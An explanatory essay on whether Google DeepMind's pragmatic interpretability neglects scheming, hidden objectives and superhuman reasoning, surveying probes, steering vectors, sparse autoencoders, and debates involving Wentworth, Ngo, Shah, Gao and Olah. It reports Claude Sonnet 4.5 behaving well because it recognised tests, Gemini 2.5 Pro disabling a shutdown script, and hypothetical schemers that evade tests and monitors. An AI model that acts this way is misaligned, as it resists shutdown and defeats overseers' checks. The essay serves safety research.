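# Whether pragmatic interpretability neglects the hardest AI safety problems

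## Two kinds of interpretability and the problems called hardest

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its insides. Nobody writes the rules that a large language model follows. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, which leaves developers with a working system they cannot read. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, wrote that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Safety was part of the appeal. Researchers hoped that if they could reverse-engineer a model completely, they could check it for deception without trusting its outputs.

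On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering over the preceding year. The team now works on problems that it thinks matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and it judges its projects by results on tasks that today's models make possible. It changed direction because the older programme had been disappointing and because newer models behaved in ways worth studying directly. The team answered the objection "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" with "Maybe?", and then conceded that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering.

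One long-standing sceptic of the field, commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, thanked Nanda for pivoting in public and called the outcome foreseeable. Another commenter complained that everyone in AI safety seemed to have given up on the fundamental problem, though he later clarified that he had other parts of the field more in mind than Nanda's team. The worry is presumably that complete understanding was the plan for catching a model that conceals what it is doing, so dropping the plan looks a lot like dropping the problem. Critics also charge that researchers will now work wherever results come easily. The team answers that it can make progress on the same dangers without complete understanding.

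### What each approach aims at

Ambitious interpretability aims for a complete or near-complete account of how a network computes its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) breaks reverse-engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defended the programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), four days after the DeepMind announcement. He admits that the field has no watertight definition of "full understanding".

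A commenter on Gao's essay questioned what full understanding of a model could mean. If it means that some person can answer any question about the model, it seems hopeless, because a large model holds far more detail than a person can. Allowing unlimited time for each question does not help, because the person would still need all the detail to show that no structure elsewhere in the network overturns their answer. The goal could be weakened to giving good informal arguments, but the commenter wondered why it should then be called ambitious. The boundary between the two approaches is therefore partly a matter of degree, at least at the modest end of the ambitious programme.

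Pragmatic interpretability is research that picks a safety problem, measures progress on a task available today, and uses the simplest method that works. The DeepMind team calls the real safety goal the North Star. An example is identifying hidden goals in powerful future systems. A proxy task is something measurable on current models that should track the North Star. For this example, researchers might train a model to have a goal they know, then see whether colleagues who haven't been told the goal can find it. Success on a good proxy task would change your mind about progress toward the North Star.

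The approach is a bit broader than the label suggests. It allows curiosity-driven exploration if the researcher stops after a set period (the team aims for two weeks) and looks for an objective check on what they found. It also allows complicated methods once simple ones have failed. The team distinguishes it from applied interpretability, where a present-day use such as catching misuse is the goal itself. Pragmatic researchers instead treat success on a present-day task as evidence about a later, harder one.

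### The tools

All four main tools work on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. We can write one such list as a vector *a*.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property. The simplest version computes a weighted sum of the activations *a*, *w·a + b*, and flags the text when the sum passes a threshold. To build a probe for hallucination, researchers collect passages in which a model made up facts and passages in which it did not, record the activations for both, and fit the weights *w* that best separate them. Researchers have to choose the property in advance, and a successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. In a companion post on research directions, Google DeepMind recommends probes as monitors largely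 because they add very little computation, as the model has already computed *a*.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from activations to change what a model does. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, explained the example that impressed him most. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% on tests for misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised the tests. Anthropic's researchers took a prompt along the lines of "you're in a test" and another along the lines of "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

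*v = a*(test) − *a*(real user)

They then subtracted *v* while the model ran the tests again, and misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. One pair of prompts was enough to produce this result. The DeepMind team notes that *v* might itself carry something that induces bad behaviour, but doubts that this explains the result.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features out of a very large set:

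*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction, and for any given piece of text almost all the strengths *f* are zero. Researchers hope that each direction will match something a person can name. Unlike a probe, an SAE does not require the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for. Two researchers supervised by the DeepMind team were using SAEs to study hallucination and came across features that were active when a model had facts about the person or thing under discussion. Changing the strength of these features could make the model invent facts about unfamiliar things, or reply "I don't know" to easy questions. The equation uses ≈ because SAEs leave part of the activation unexplained, and the team sees no sign of that error going away.

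A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. In the standard example, from 2022, a small language model correctly continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit researchers found for this behaviour contains more than two dozen attention heads, which are components that move information between words. They did not try to explain the network's other main type of component. To test a circuit, researchers overwrite everything outside it, for instance with average values, and check whether the behaviour survives. This tests faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the computation the model performs.

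Circuits are the natural unit of analysis for ambitious interpretability. Pragmatic researchers try probes and steering vectors first. Both kinds of work use SAEs. The DeepMind team adopted SAEs as a possible way to read any activation, and still considers them useful for finding hypotheses that nobody had thought of.

### Internals, understanding, or either

In an appendix to the December post, the team sorts research by whether the method uses the model's internals (white-box) or only its inputs and outputs (black-box), and by whether the purpose is to understand the model.

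| | To understand the model | For some other purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Looks inside (white-box) | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing a circuit | "Model internals", such as steering or monitoring with probes |
| Inputs and outputs only (black-box) | Black-box interpretability, such as reading the model's written reasoning | Standard machine learning, such as training on better data |

The team used to work only in the top-left cell. Its scope now includes three of the four cells, all except standard machine learning. The team describes this as a move from "mechanistic and interpretability" to "mechanistic or interpretability".

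Oddly, this puts the Sonnet 4.5 work, the team's leading example of what pragmatic interpretability can do, in the top-right cell. Anthropic's researchers used the model's internals to control it but understood very little of what was going on inside. Another of the team's main examples falls in the bottom-left cell. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Without examining the model's internals, the team read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts), guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown came first. After that, the model always complied.

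Much of pragmatic interpretability is therefore not interpretability in the older sense. The Google DeepMind team agrees, and says the semantics are unimportant. That is probably right for the team's own planning, but the distinction matters more to anyone counting achievements, because a success in the top-right cell is weak evidence that researchers are learning to understand models.

### Three hard problems

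Scheming is a model's covert pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend, while it appears to comply. What makes it hard is that a competent schemer may behave well whenever anyone tests it. Say a model passes a hundred safety tests. An honest model would very likely pass them, and so would a schemer that recognises tests. In the language of probability, the evidence changes the odds that the model is a schemer by the factor

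P(passes | schemer) / P(passes | honest)

and if both probabilities are close to 1, so is the factor, and the hundred tests have taught the evaluator almost nothing. A clumsy schemer is a much smaller problem, since it gives itself away.

Catching a model doing something harmful does not establish whether it meant to do harm, either. In their companion post, Google DeepMind's researchers imagine a model that inserts a security hole into important monitoring code, which might be scheming or a mistake. If the model does such things constantly, evidence of scheming accumulates, but if it does them rarely and hides the traces, they look like the occasional errors of an honest model, and investigators may never find conclusive proof. The team acknowledges that the Gemini case was far easier, because the model disabled the script openly and its written reasoning pointed to the cause.

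A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose. It need not involve scheming. A model might have picked up a habit of favouring whatever its graders reward, with no plan behind it, and never mention this. Hidden objectives are hard to study in real models because auditors cannot check their findings against a known answer. If an audit finds nothing, they cannot tell whether there was nothing to find or their tools missed it. If it finds something, they cannot confirm whether it is the true goal, part of it, or just a plausible story. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately made to show a known problem. They plant a goal in one and score auditors on whether they find it, though the scores may not carry over to goals that nobody planted.

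Superhuman cognition is reasoning that humans cannot check by reading a model's outputs. Sharkey and colleagues point to protein structure as an area where AI already solves problems that people cannot. A laboratory can check those predictions against the real molecule. There may be no such experiment for a long strategic plan, or for an argument that some new AI design is safe, and then a reader who cannot follow the reasoning has no other way to check it. The DeepMind team suggests practising for this today by forbidding researchers to read the model's outputs and letting them show those outputs only to a weaker model. This reproduces the reader's inability to check the outputs but not the unfamiliar reasoning, since people could still follow the reasoning of the model under study if they looked.

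A related case is that of some experimental models that do their intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of words, which leaves no text to read. The team calls detecting deception in such models extremely important, and mostly proposes to wait, because nobody knows yet what the mature versions will look like.

### Three meanings of neglect

People who say that pragmatic interpretability neglects these problems can mean quite different things, and evidence against one version often leaves the others untouched.

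The charge of neglect may mean that too few people work on the hardest problems, which more hiring would fix. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of research agendas, puts pragmatic interpretability at 30 to 60 full-time equivalents. That estimate is rough, and it does not show how many of these people work on scheming. The category is also loosely defined, since the names listed under it include the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The DeepMind team also uses the word "neglected", but for the kind of work it favors. It calls task-grounded work the most neglected and tractable part of interpretability, and believes that most of the field prefers curiosity-driven basic science. It admits, though, that it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

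They may mean that researchers use the wrong measure of success. In that case, a field could have plenty of researchers explicitly working on scheming and still fail to address it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It would score well on a benchmark made of such admissions but fail on real strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds on the two-by-two table to make a broader complaint. It distinguishes two measures of success, whether researchers learned something real about the model and whether a chosen metric moved, and predicts that anyone who tries to keep both will end up keeping only the metric. Its main example is a method that uses one language model to put another's activations into words. The method's developers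 warn that the words may describe structure that is not there. That is a fair worry about the method, but one example is weak evidence for the general prediction.

Or they may mean that the methods cannot address the problem even in principle, in which case neither more staff nor a better metric would help. A commenter on Gao's essay gave an extreme version of this claim, that a sufficiently capable AI might encrypt its thoughts and comply with every evaluation until it was too late. The commenter was criticizing pragmatic and black-box methods, but ambitious work faces a similar objection, that nobody can rule out hidden structure somewhere in a large network. Saying that a method cannot work in principle is a stronger claim than saying that current methods fail, or that a problem cannot be studied until better models exist, as the DeepMind team says of reasoning in vectors. Disappointing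 experiments cannot establish the stronger claim, because a method that only needs more work would produce the same results. Its defenders need an argument about what any method of that type could detect.

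## The charge that research goes where results are easy to measure

The complaint that safety researchers work wherever results come easily is older than Google DeepMind's change of direction. John Wentworth made a particularly blunt version of it a year earlier, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). Alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that reliably do what their developers intend, and Wentworth thinks most people working on it are wasting their time. He compares them to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. In his view, they choose easy problems over ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. He aimed this streetlight critique at the whole field, not at interpretability in particular.

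Wentworth says early on that he will mostly take the charge as given. He writes that going through every research programme and showing that it misses the point would take hundreds of pages, so he links to a series of his own essays and to Nate Soares's *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*, and asks people to have that argument there. He instead offers an explanation of how a field could end up working where results are easy to measure. The explanation is partly about who stays in the field and partly about how researchers think, and the part about who stays is much stronger.

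### Who stays

Wentworth imagines two new researchers with similar degrees, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. Bob spends his on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress on it, and leaves for technical governance. Bob ends up with some toy results. Wentworth does not think Bob has made progress on anything that matters. But funders can easily see that Bob is producing something, and it is very hard to measure whether his work makes humanity safer, so he carries on and they keep paying him.

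Nobody in this story behaves badly. Alice is right to leave, and a funder who can see only outputs has some reason to prefer Bob. The skew comes from adding up many such decisions, and it can build quickly. Take some invented numbers. Fifty people start on easy problems and fifty on hard ones, and each year 70% of the people on easy problems stay, against 42.5% of the people on hard ones. After three years:

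easy: 50 × 0.70³ ≈ 17.2

hard: 50 × 0.425³ ≈ 3.8

About 18% of the remaining people (3.8 of 21) now work on hard problems, down from half, although nobody has changed their mind about which problems matter.

A real field also takes in new people. If another 50 start on each kind of problem every year, the numbers eventually settle at 50/(1 − 0.70) ≈ 167 on easy problems and 50/(1 − 0.425) ≈ 87 on hard ones, which leaves about 34% of the field on hard problems. That is less lopsided than the field Wentworth describes. To match his description, either the gap in retention would have to be wider than in this example, or more newcomers would have to start on easy problems than on hard ones. If only 15 of every 100 newcomers begin on hard problems, the same retention rates leave about 8% of the field working on them. Wentworth does think that newcomers lean toward easy problems from the start,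 which is why he adds a psychological explanation to the one based on selection.

Neither calculation takes into account which problems are worth solving. Wentworth concedes this, and says that under his model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. You would expect most people in a field to work on easy problems whether selection had misled the field or it had chosen well, so the number of people working on them can't show which happened.

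It also matters who the four remaining people are. If people leave hard problems because they aren't making progress, the ones who stay may be those who are. Wentworth has met such people, mostly physicists, and says the field was not weeding them out, because many of them were making progress. The field loses out when selection removes someone who would have had results in the fifth year but had none in the second. Wentworth gives no estimate of how often that happens. Alice and Bob are imaginary, and he gives no real retention figures for either kind of problem, though in principle somebody could collect them.

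He adds a special case for AI companies. An imaginary chief executive wants to win the race to AGI but also needs a safety strategy, and consults two prominent thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other holds a view that, if interpreted loosely, makes racing look acceptable. The company adopts the second view, and an even more convenient version of it spreads among the staff.

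The same suspicion applies to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, since it works for such a company. The team considers the objection that it turned pragmatic to prove itself useful to Google, and answers that it has a lot of autonomy and simply thinks this is the best approach. That may well be true, but it doesn't rule out selection, because a company can hire and keep people who sincerely hold views it finds comfortable. The team's better reply is that people outside AGI companies, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, have argued for broadly the same approach.

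### Flinching away

The psychological story has a third imaginary researcher, Carol, who also takes up eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to watch it. This is a deep difficulty because, in extreme cases, the tampering makes problems undetectable. Researchers then cannot try something, see it fail and fix it, and have no trustworthy signal to train on. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors at all. Wentworth says this is the first time she thinks about the core of the problem. She sees nowhere to start and within seconds turns back to something easier.

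In Wentworth's account, Carol flinches away from the hard problem and then finds reasons for doing so. She may add an assumption that simplifies the problem, then insist that the problem is impossible without it. (This apparently happened very reliably at a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You on the first attempt.) She may say that working on the easier version will make useful marginal progress, or that her work should help with near-term AI, which can then help with the harder problem. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she just doesn't consider whether the easier problem leads anywhere, because the people around her act as if her work is useful.

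Some of that surely happens. But two of Carol's excuses are very close to what pragmatic researchers openly say in defence of their work. The DeepMind team studies easier versions of future problems on present-day models and hopes that the progress carries over. Wentworth declined to argue about whether such reasons are good, saying that the details of a rationalisation hardly matter because someone who loses one will promptly find another. However, a researcher who flinched from a hard problem and a researcher with a good reason would often give the same reason, so hearing it is almost no evidence either way. The only way to tell them apart is to check whether the reason is good.

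A reviewer on LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, criticised it for armchair psychologising about opponents' "cognitive deficits" and thought most of it came down to taste, with someone who likes physics-style approaches lamenting that the average researcher does not. Another reviewer, who came back to the essay later, found its account of flinching insightful but thought that people with good research taste could do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without confronting the central problem directly.

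Commenters on the essay offered anecdotes on both sides. One doubted that flinching happens much, since people in the field win approval for pointing out new difficulties. Another replied that it certainly does, and that five years earlier researchers used to say openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat. Commenters also gave two conflicting estimates, both based on impressions of people they knew. One guessed that more than 90% of the money goes to people who do not seriously claim to be working on anything that would plausibly help, and noted that the figure needed a citation. Another thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing what looked like good work on the big problem, but said that researchers they didn't know were probably somewhat worse.

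A more useful argument from the same thread does not depend on what anyone is feeling. The argument is that researchers who learn their approach cannot solve alignment tend to reply that it may be one part of a larger solution. But nobody knows what that solution looks like, and designing a part for it without knowing is a difficult task that most of them have not attempted. A researcher can answer this criticism by describing a plausible larger plan and how their work fits into it, which other people can then judge.

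Wentworth argues that people who can make progress on a hard problem have no reason to avoid it. He therefore wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, who would form a community mostly separate from the existing one. He blames the present situation on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs. The hostile reviewer replies that Wentworth is wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of the scholars at MATS, a research training programme, and finds "recruit smarter people" an uninteresting proposal. The proposal would at least raise the share of researchers who keep working on hard problems if Wentworth is right about who can see a way to make progress, but his evidence for that is his own experience of the people he has met.

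### When the light is the right place to look

The same reviewer's main objection, on the page of *The Field of AI Alignment*, is that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. A less important problem can still deserve the effort if work on it is much more likely to succeed. A commenter on the DeepMind announcement used the streetlight joke to make the same point, saying that it makes sense to look under the lamp post first because if the keys are there, you will find them sooner.

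When is that good advice? Let *p* be the probability that the keys are under the light. Let *a* be the chance that a search under the light finds them if they are there, and *b* the chance that an equally long search in the dark finds them if they are there. The light is the better place to start if

*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1. If *p* is 0.3, searching under the light succeeds with probability 0.27 and searching in the dark with probability 0.07, so the light is a much better place to search, even though the keys are more than twice as likely to be in the dark. If *p* is 0.05, the probabilities are 0.045 and 0.095, and the dark is the better place. The two are equal when *p* is 0.1. The drunk in the joke is ridiculous because he knows that he lost the keys in the park, so his *p* is zero.

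So the joke works only if you already accept the point in dispute. Wentworth writes as if *p* were close to zero for most alignment research, while his reviewer clearly thinks it is higher. Neither gives a number or a way to estimate one.

The tractability defence also has a limit that its users tend to leave out. Say *p* is 0.3, and the search under the light fails. The probability that the keys are under the light after all drops to

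(0.3 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.04

which is below the break-even point, so the searcher should now go into the dark. The same sum applies to a second person who arrives while someone is already searching under the light. An independent second search there adds only 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027 to the chance of success, against 0.07 for a search in the dark. A research area takes far longer to exhaust than a patch of pavement, so it can usefully employ many more than one person. Still, a good argument for one researcher to take the tractable problem is not an argument for nearly everyone to take it.

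Moving on also requires noticing that the search has failed. The drunk can notice this because he knows what his keys look like. But Bob, in Wentworth's story, keeps finding small results, and if he cannot tell whether they bear on the real problem, he will never conclude that he is looking in the wrong place. This seems to me the most serious form of the streetlight critique, because it applies even to someone who was right to start under the light.

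A commenter sympathetic to Wentworth granted that streetlighting is a reasonable way to run a young science, and expected the field as it stood in 2024 to solve the real problems that way eventually. The commenter objected that alignment has a tight deadline and needs new ideas about minds. The need for new ideas lowers *p*, so it does support searching in the dark, but the deadline alone doesn't, because the same inequality applies to someone with time for only one search. Google DeepMind's team draws the opposite conclusion from the same worry. It thinks AGI could plausibly arrive within two to five years, so it particularly values work that produces benefits in that window.

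Leo Gao, who defended ambitious interpretability a year later, gave a different reply in the comments on Wentworth's essay. He argued that in many fields most work is bad, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. If that is normal, a large share of poor work in alignment doesn't show that the field is failing unusually badly. This is a fair correction to Wentworth's tone, since he writes as if the field were a lost cause. It also means that in the invented example, the 18% matters much less than whether the four people still working on hard problems are any good, and whether four are enough to solve those problems in time.

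### The charge against interpretability

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* applies the selection argument to interpretability. Pragmatic researchers judge interpretability methods against black-box methods, which take less effort. The paper concludes that work survives if it beat the easier method, whether or not it taught anyone something about the model. This seems right as a description of the incentive. But beating a simple baseline is hard, and a lot of easy work fails to do it, so this selection differs from the kind that keeps Bob employed. Bob only has to produce something, while a pragmatic researcher has to produce something that works better than asking the model.

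Wentworth thinks that researchers drift toward whatever gives tangible results, but Google DeepMind's team thinks that the field leans too far toward curiosity-driven basic science, because many researchers find that work the most appealing. The team also sees a strong bias among interpretability researchers, itself included, toward fancy and intellectually satisfying techniques. Both accounts could be true of different people, but the two tendencies cannot both be the main problem with interpretability, and neither side has measured how common each one is.

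The history of Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests that researchers with ambitious goals can also favor work whose results are easy to measure. For much of 2024, while still pursuing the ambitious goal, the team worked on SAEs and tracked progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations for a given number of active features. This accuracy was easy to compute, and the team found designs that improved it. But nobody could say how much a slightly smaller error mattered, or how small it had to be before an SAE was useful for any particular purpose. The team now regards this as a significant tactical mistake, and it is about as clear an example of working where measurement is easy as anyone in this dispute has produced.

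Richard Ngo, the commenter who complained that everyone seemed to have given up, made a version of the charge against pragmatic interpretability in a comment under Google DeepMind's announcement. His narrower objection to the announcement was to choosing research by its theory of change (a story about how the work will lead to a good outcome) and by whether it will pay off within ten years. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would do for the world, especially before they had the theories, and Ngo expects this kind of planning to steer people away from similar discoveries.

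The rest of his comment concerned AI safety at large. After Rohin Shah objected to it, Ngo sorted the work into three categories:

| Category | What the work is for | Where Ngo puts interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Political | Evidence that persuades politicians and company leaders, with no attempt to make models more aligned | Where pragmatic work may mostly end up |
| 2. Engineering | Making models more aligned by whatever works | Where pragmatic work nominally belongs |
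| 3. Science | Understanding that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and that would let people know in advance that a solution works | What ambitious work was attempting |

He fears that the field will slide down these categories. His example is one of the DeepMind team's own goals, to stop models acting differently when someone tests them. Work on this goal could be one stage in fixing a misaligned model, but it could also drift into producing better evidence to show to politicians and the heads of AI companies.

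Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 exposed misbehaviour instead of reducing it, and was meant to help with an audit before release. The result was therefore evidence, as Ngo predicts. But it was evidence for people deciding what to do about a particular model, which is quite different from a memo to a senator, and engineers have to find a fault before they can fix it. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had considered the reverse, steering the released model to think it was always being tested, so that it would always behave. That would be engineering in Ngo's sense, and it would use much the same discovery. Whether such work drifts into politics seems to depend more on what the company does with it than on the method, and Ngo gave no example of an interpretability project that had already drifted.

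He took back much of what he had said as the exchange went on. He regretted using the word "marginalist" for people who seek small improvements, because it conflated engineering with politics. He called pragmatic interpretability significantly more principled than the other projects he had listed. He said "given up" should have been something closer to "given up on tackling the most fundamental aspects of the problem". He still held that research has to attempt something principled before anyone can count on it to do good. By that standard, he would vouch for only about two parts of AI safety, mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations (the theoretical study of what goal-directed agents are). He sees engineering as relying on luck, and thinks it can easily do harm.

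Shah, whom Google DeepMind's team credits with having been right about many of its points well before the team was, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. He thinks several kinds of incremental work could determine whether a catastrophe happens, including monitoring a model's chain of thought, interpreting reasoning models, and AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing serious damage even if it is trying to. He accepted that any of these efforts could backfire but expected them to reduce risk substantially overall. He also conceded that such work might succeed without anyone being able to know in advance that it would. Being able to know in advance is a large part of why Ngo values science.

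Shah then pressed on what looked to him like an inconsistency. Ngo puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 50%, yet doubts that engineering reliably helps. Shah thinks of success in a complicated situation as an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *x* stands for everything that improves the odds. Raising *x* by 0.2 lifts a 50% chance of success to about 55%, but lifts a 5% chance only to about 6%. Someone who thinks the odds are middling should therefore expect many small improvements to be worth making, and someone who thinks small improvements are useless should probably be very pessimistic.

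Shah mentioned some ways his argument could fail, which he considered exotic. One is that there might be a 70% chance that the world is almost certainly fine and a 30% chance that it is almost certainly doomed, so small improvements achieve little in either case. That does not seem so exotic for scheming. Perhaps the usual ways of training a powerful model nearly always produce a schemer that can beat modest safeguards, or perhaps they almost never produce one, and nobody knows which. The average risk across the two possibilities would then look middling, even though small improvements would barely reduce the risk in either one. If there are instead many intermediate cases, with schemers that are clumsy or only sometimes deceptive, Shah's argument holds and incremental detection is worth a great deal.

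Another participant pointed out that Ngo had combined the complaint that the field does not try to understand intelligence with the complaint that it does not try to align systems smarter than people. The participant thought that mainstream researchers had much more sympathy with the second complaint, and said that Nanda had expressed the same view. Only the second complaint concerns neglect of the hardest problems. Ngo categorizes research by its method and purpose, not by the difficulty of the problem, so a team could do only engineering and spend all of its time on scheming.

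## The case for pursuing full understanding

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is the most direct reply to Google DeepMind, and it disputes reports that the ambitious programme is dead. Gao accepts that less ambitious approaches bring more immediate value. He thinks full understanding is worth the wait because it would show what a model is doing when its behaviour alone can't, and would help developers find out that a safety method is going to fail before it does.

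### Telling apart models that behave alike

Gao compares experiments on a model's behaviour to a crude way of fixing software, in which a programmer adds lines that print the value of some variable, runs the program, looks at the output and guesses again. Each run gives a few bits of information, and the resulting picture may be misleading. A debugger pauses the program and lets the programmer inspect its internal state. Programmers who start using one suddenly notice that they were wrong about things they had never thought to question.

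The comparison fits scheming well, since more tests of the same kind won't distinguish a competent schemer from an honest model, but seeing the mechanism might. Suppose auditors find machinery that checks for signs of a test and uses the result to determine whether the model obeys. To use invented numbers, if 90% of schemers and 5% of honest models have such machinery, finding it multiplies the odds of scheming by 0.90/0.05 = 18, which raises the probability from 1% to about 15%. Amodei makes the same complaint about relying on behaviour in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), comparing it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

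The debugger analogy doesn't by itself favour the ambitious programme, because pragmatic researchers also look inside models. Anthropic exposed misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by steering it, without understanding much about the model. The case for full understanding also depends on the claim that quick looks inside a model will often mislead researchers.

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives an example of how probes can mislead researchers. Image models reliably contain a dog-head detector, and the layer just before it contains detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on that earlier layer will predict dog heads very accurately by adding up the outputs of the snout, fur and eye detectors. A researcher may then report a dog-head detector in a layer that doesn't have one. A probe for deception could similarly add up things that accompanied deception in the training examples,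 and it would then miss a lie that came without them.

Olah concludes that someone who starts with a plausible guess and searches for evidence will probably find some, even if the guess is wrong, because many computations in a network correlate with it. He therefore wants to start from the smallest parts, because researchers can use mathematical reasoning to check a claim about what a small enough circuit does. He doesn't expect them to work at that level forever, just as programmers don't write everything in machine instructions, but he wants them to be able to check a larger claim by reducing it to small ones.

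The hypothetical 5% above shows why this might matter. Many honest models may notice that they are being tested, so a probe that detects this awareness provides only weak evidence of scheming. Far fewer honest models would obey only because they had noticed the test. To find out whether a model is doing this, auditors have to trace at least part of the computation to see how the model uses the information that it is being tested.

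### Knowing when a method will stop working

Second, Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models. A developer who fixes a model without knowing why the fix works is like someone who toggles vaguely relevant settings until broken software runs again, and has no idea what will break it next. Gao believes many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point, and that the people using them are hoping the methods last long enough.

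If auditors repeated the Sonnet 4.5 subtraction on a later model that represented its suspicion of a test differently, the subtraction might have no effect. The model would then still suspect a test and behave well. The auditors would see 0% misbehaviour, the same result they would get from a model that behaves well whether or not it suspects a test. Someone who knew how Sonnet 4.5 used its suspicion could at least check whether the later model used it the same way.

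Olah's analogy for this kind of warning is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law works very well until the gas condenses into a liquid. A theory of molecules can predict that exception because it includes the attraction between molecules, which the law ignores. Olah hopes that an account of circuits will likewise predict exceptions to the large-scale regularities people observe in AI models.

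Unlike water molecules, however, circuits may differ from one model to another. Olah calls the hope that they are the same in every model "universality". If universality is mostly false, he writes, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. His evidence for it comes largely from image models. Gao makes a similar bet when he suggests that a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

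In a comment on Gao's essay, a mathematician raised the related worry that researchers might find a valid explanation for each small region of the data a model encounters, but no single explanation that covers them all. Knowing why a safety method works in the regions they have studied would then give them little warning of failure in a new one, which is where Gao wants the warning.

### From "rarely" to "never"

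Gao's two arguments are about better evidence. Olah originally hoped for something stronger, which was to support claims such as "the model will never lie to us". Tests of a model's outputs can't do that. Let L(*x*) be 1 if the model lies in situation *x* and 0 if it doesn't. Testing gives an estimate of an average, and Olah wants a statement about every case:

tested: the average of L(*x*) over situations like those in the test is small

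wanted: L(*x*) = 0 for every possible *x*

Say a developer samples 3,000 conversations at random and finds no lies. Since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, the developer can be about 95% confident that the model lies in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The model could still lie in almost 100,000 out of 100 million conversations. The estimate also assumes that later conversations resemble the sampled ones, which would be false for a schemer that waits for a special opportunity.

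Olah suggested that a complete list of a model's features might let researchers go through everything the model could do, including things it had never done. The main obstacle was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said the plan had a significant chance of failing.

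The list is still far from complete. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the company had found at most about 3% of them. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah as saying that much of what is inside networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". In a May 2026 speech at the Vatican, reported in NDTV's *What Happens Inside AI's Mind Is "Mysterious, Unsettling"*, he said that his team keeps finding things that are "mysterious, even unsettling", such as internal states that work like joy or fear, and that he doesn't know what they mean. He evidently still thinks there is much to find, but nothing in those remarks suggests that a full inventory is close.

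Amodei asks for less than full understanding. He wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, and he would bet strongly on a mature version within five to ten years of 2025. He also set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Such a scan would be very useful, but it would fall well short of a guarantee, because it could easily miss a model that hides its goals competently. Amodei says that the race between interpretability and AI progress is not all-or-nothing and that each advance helps a bit, a view that Google DeepMind's team could fully accept.

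### The limit on using a partial signal

One reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* adds that there is a limit to how useful many pragmatic methods can be, because they amount to finding a signal of bad behaviour and then changing the model until the signal goes away. Some of those changes remove the behaviour, but others only hide it from the detector, and the harder developers optimise against the signal, the more they reward hiding. Using the signal to choose between ways of training should cause less hiding than training directly against it, but the commenter expects this only to slow the problem down.

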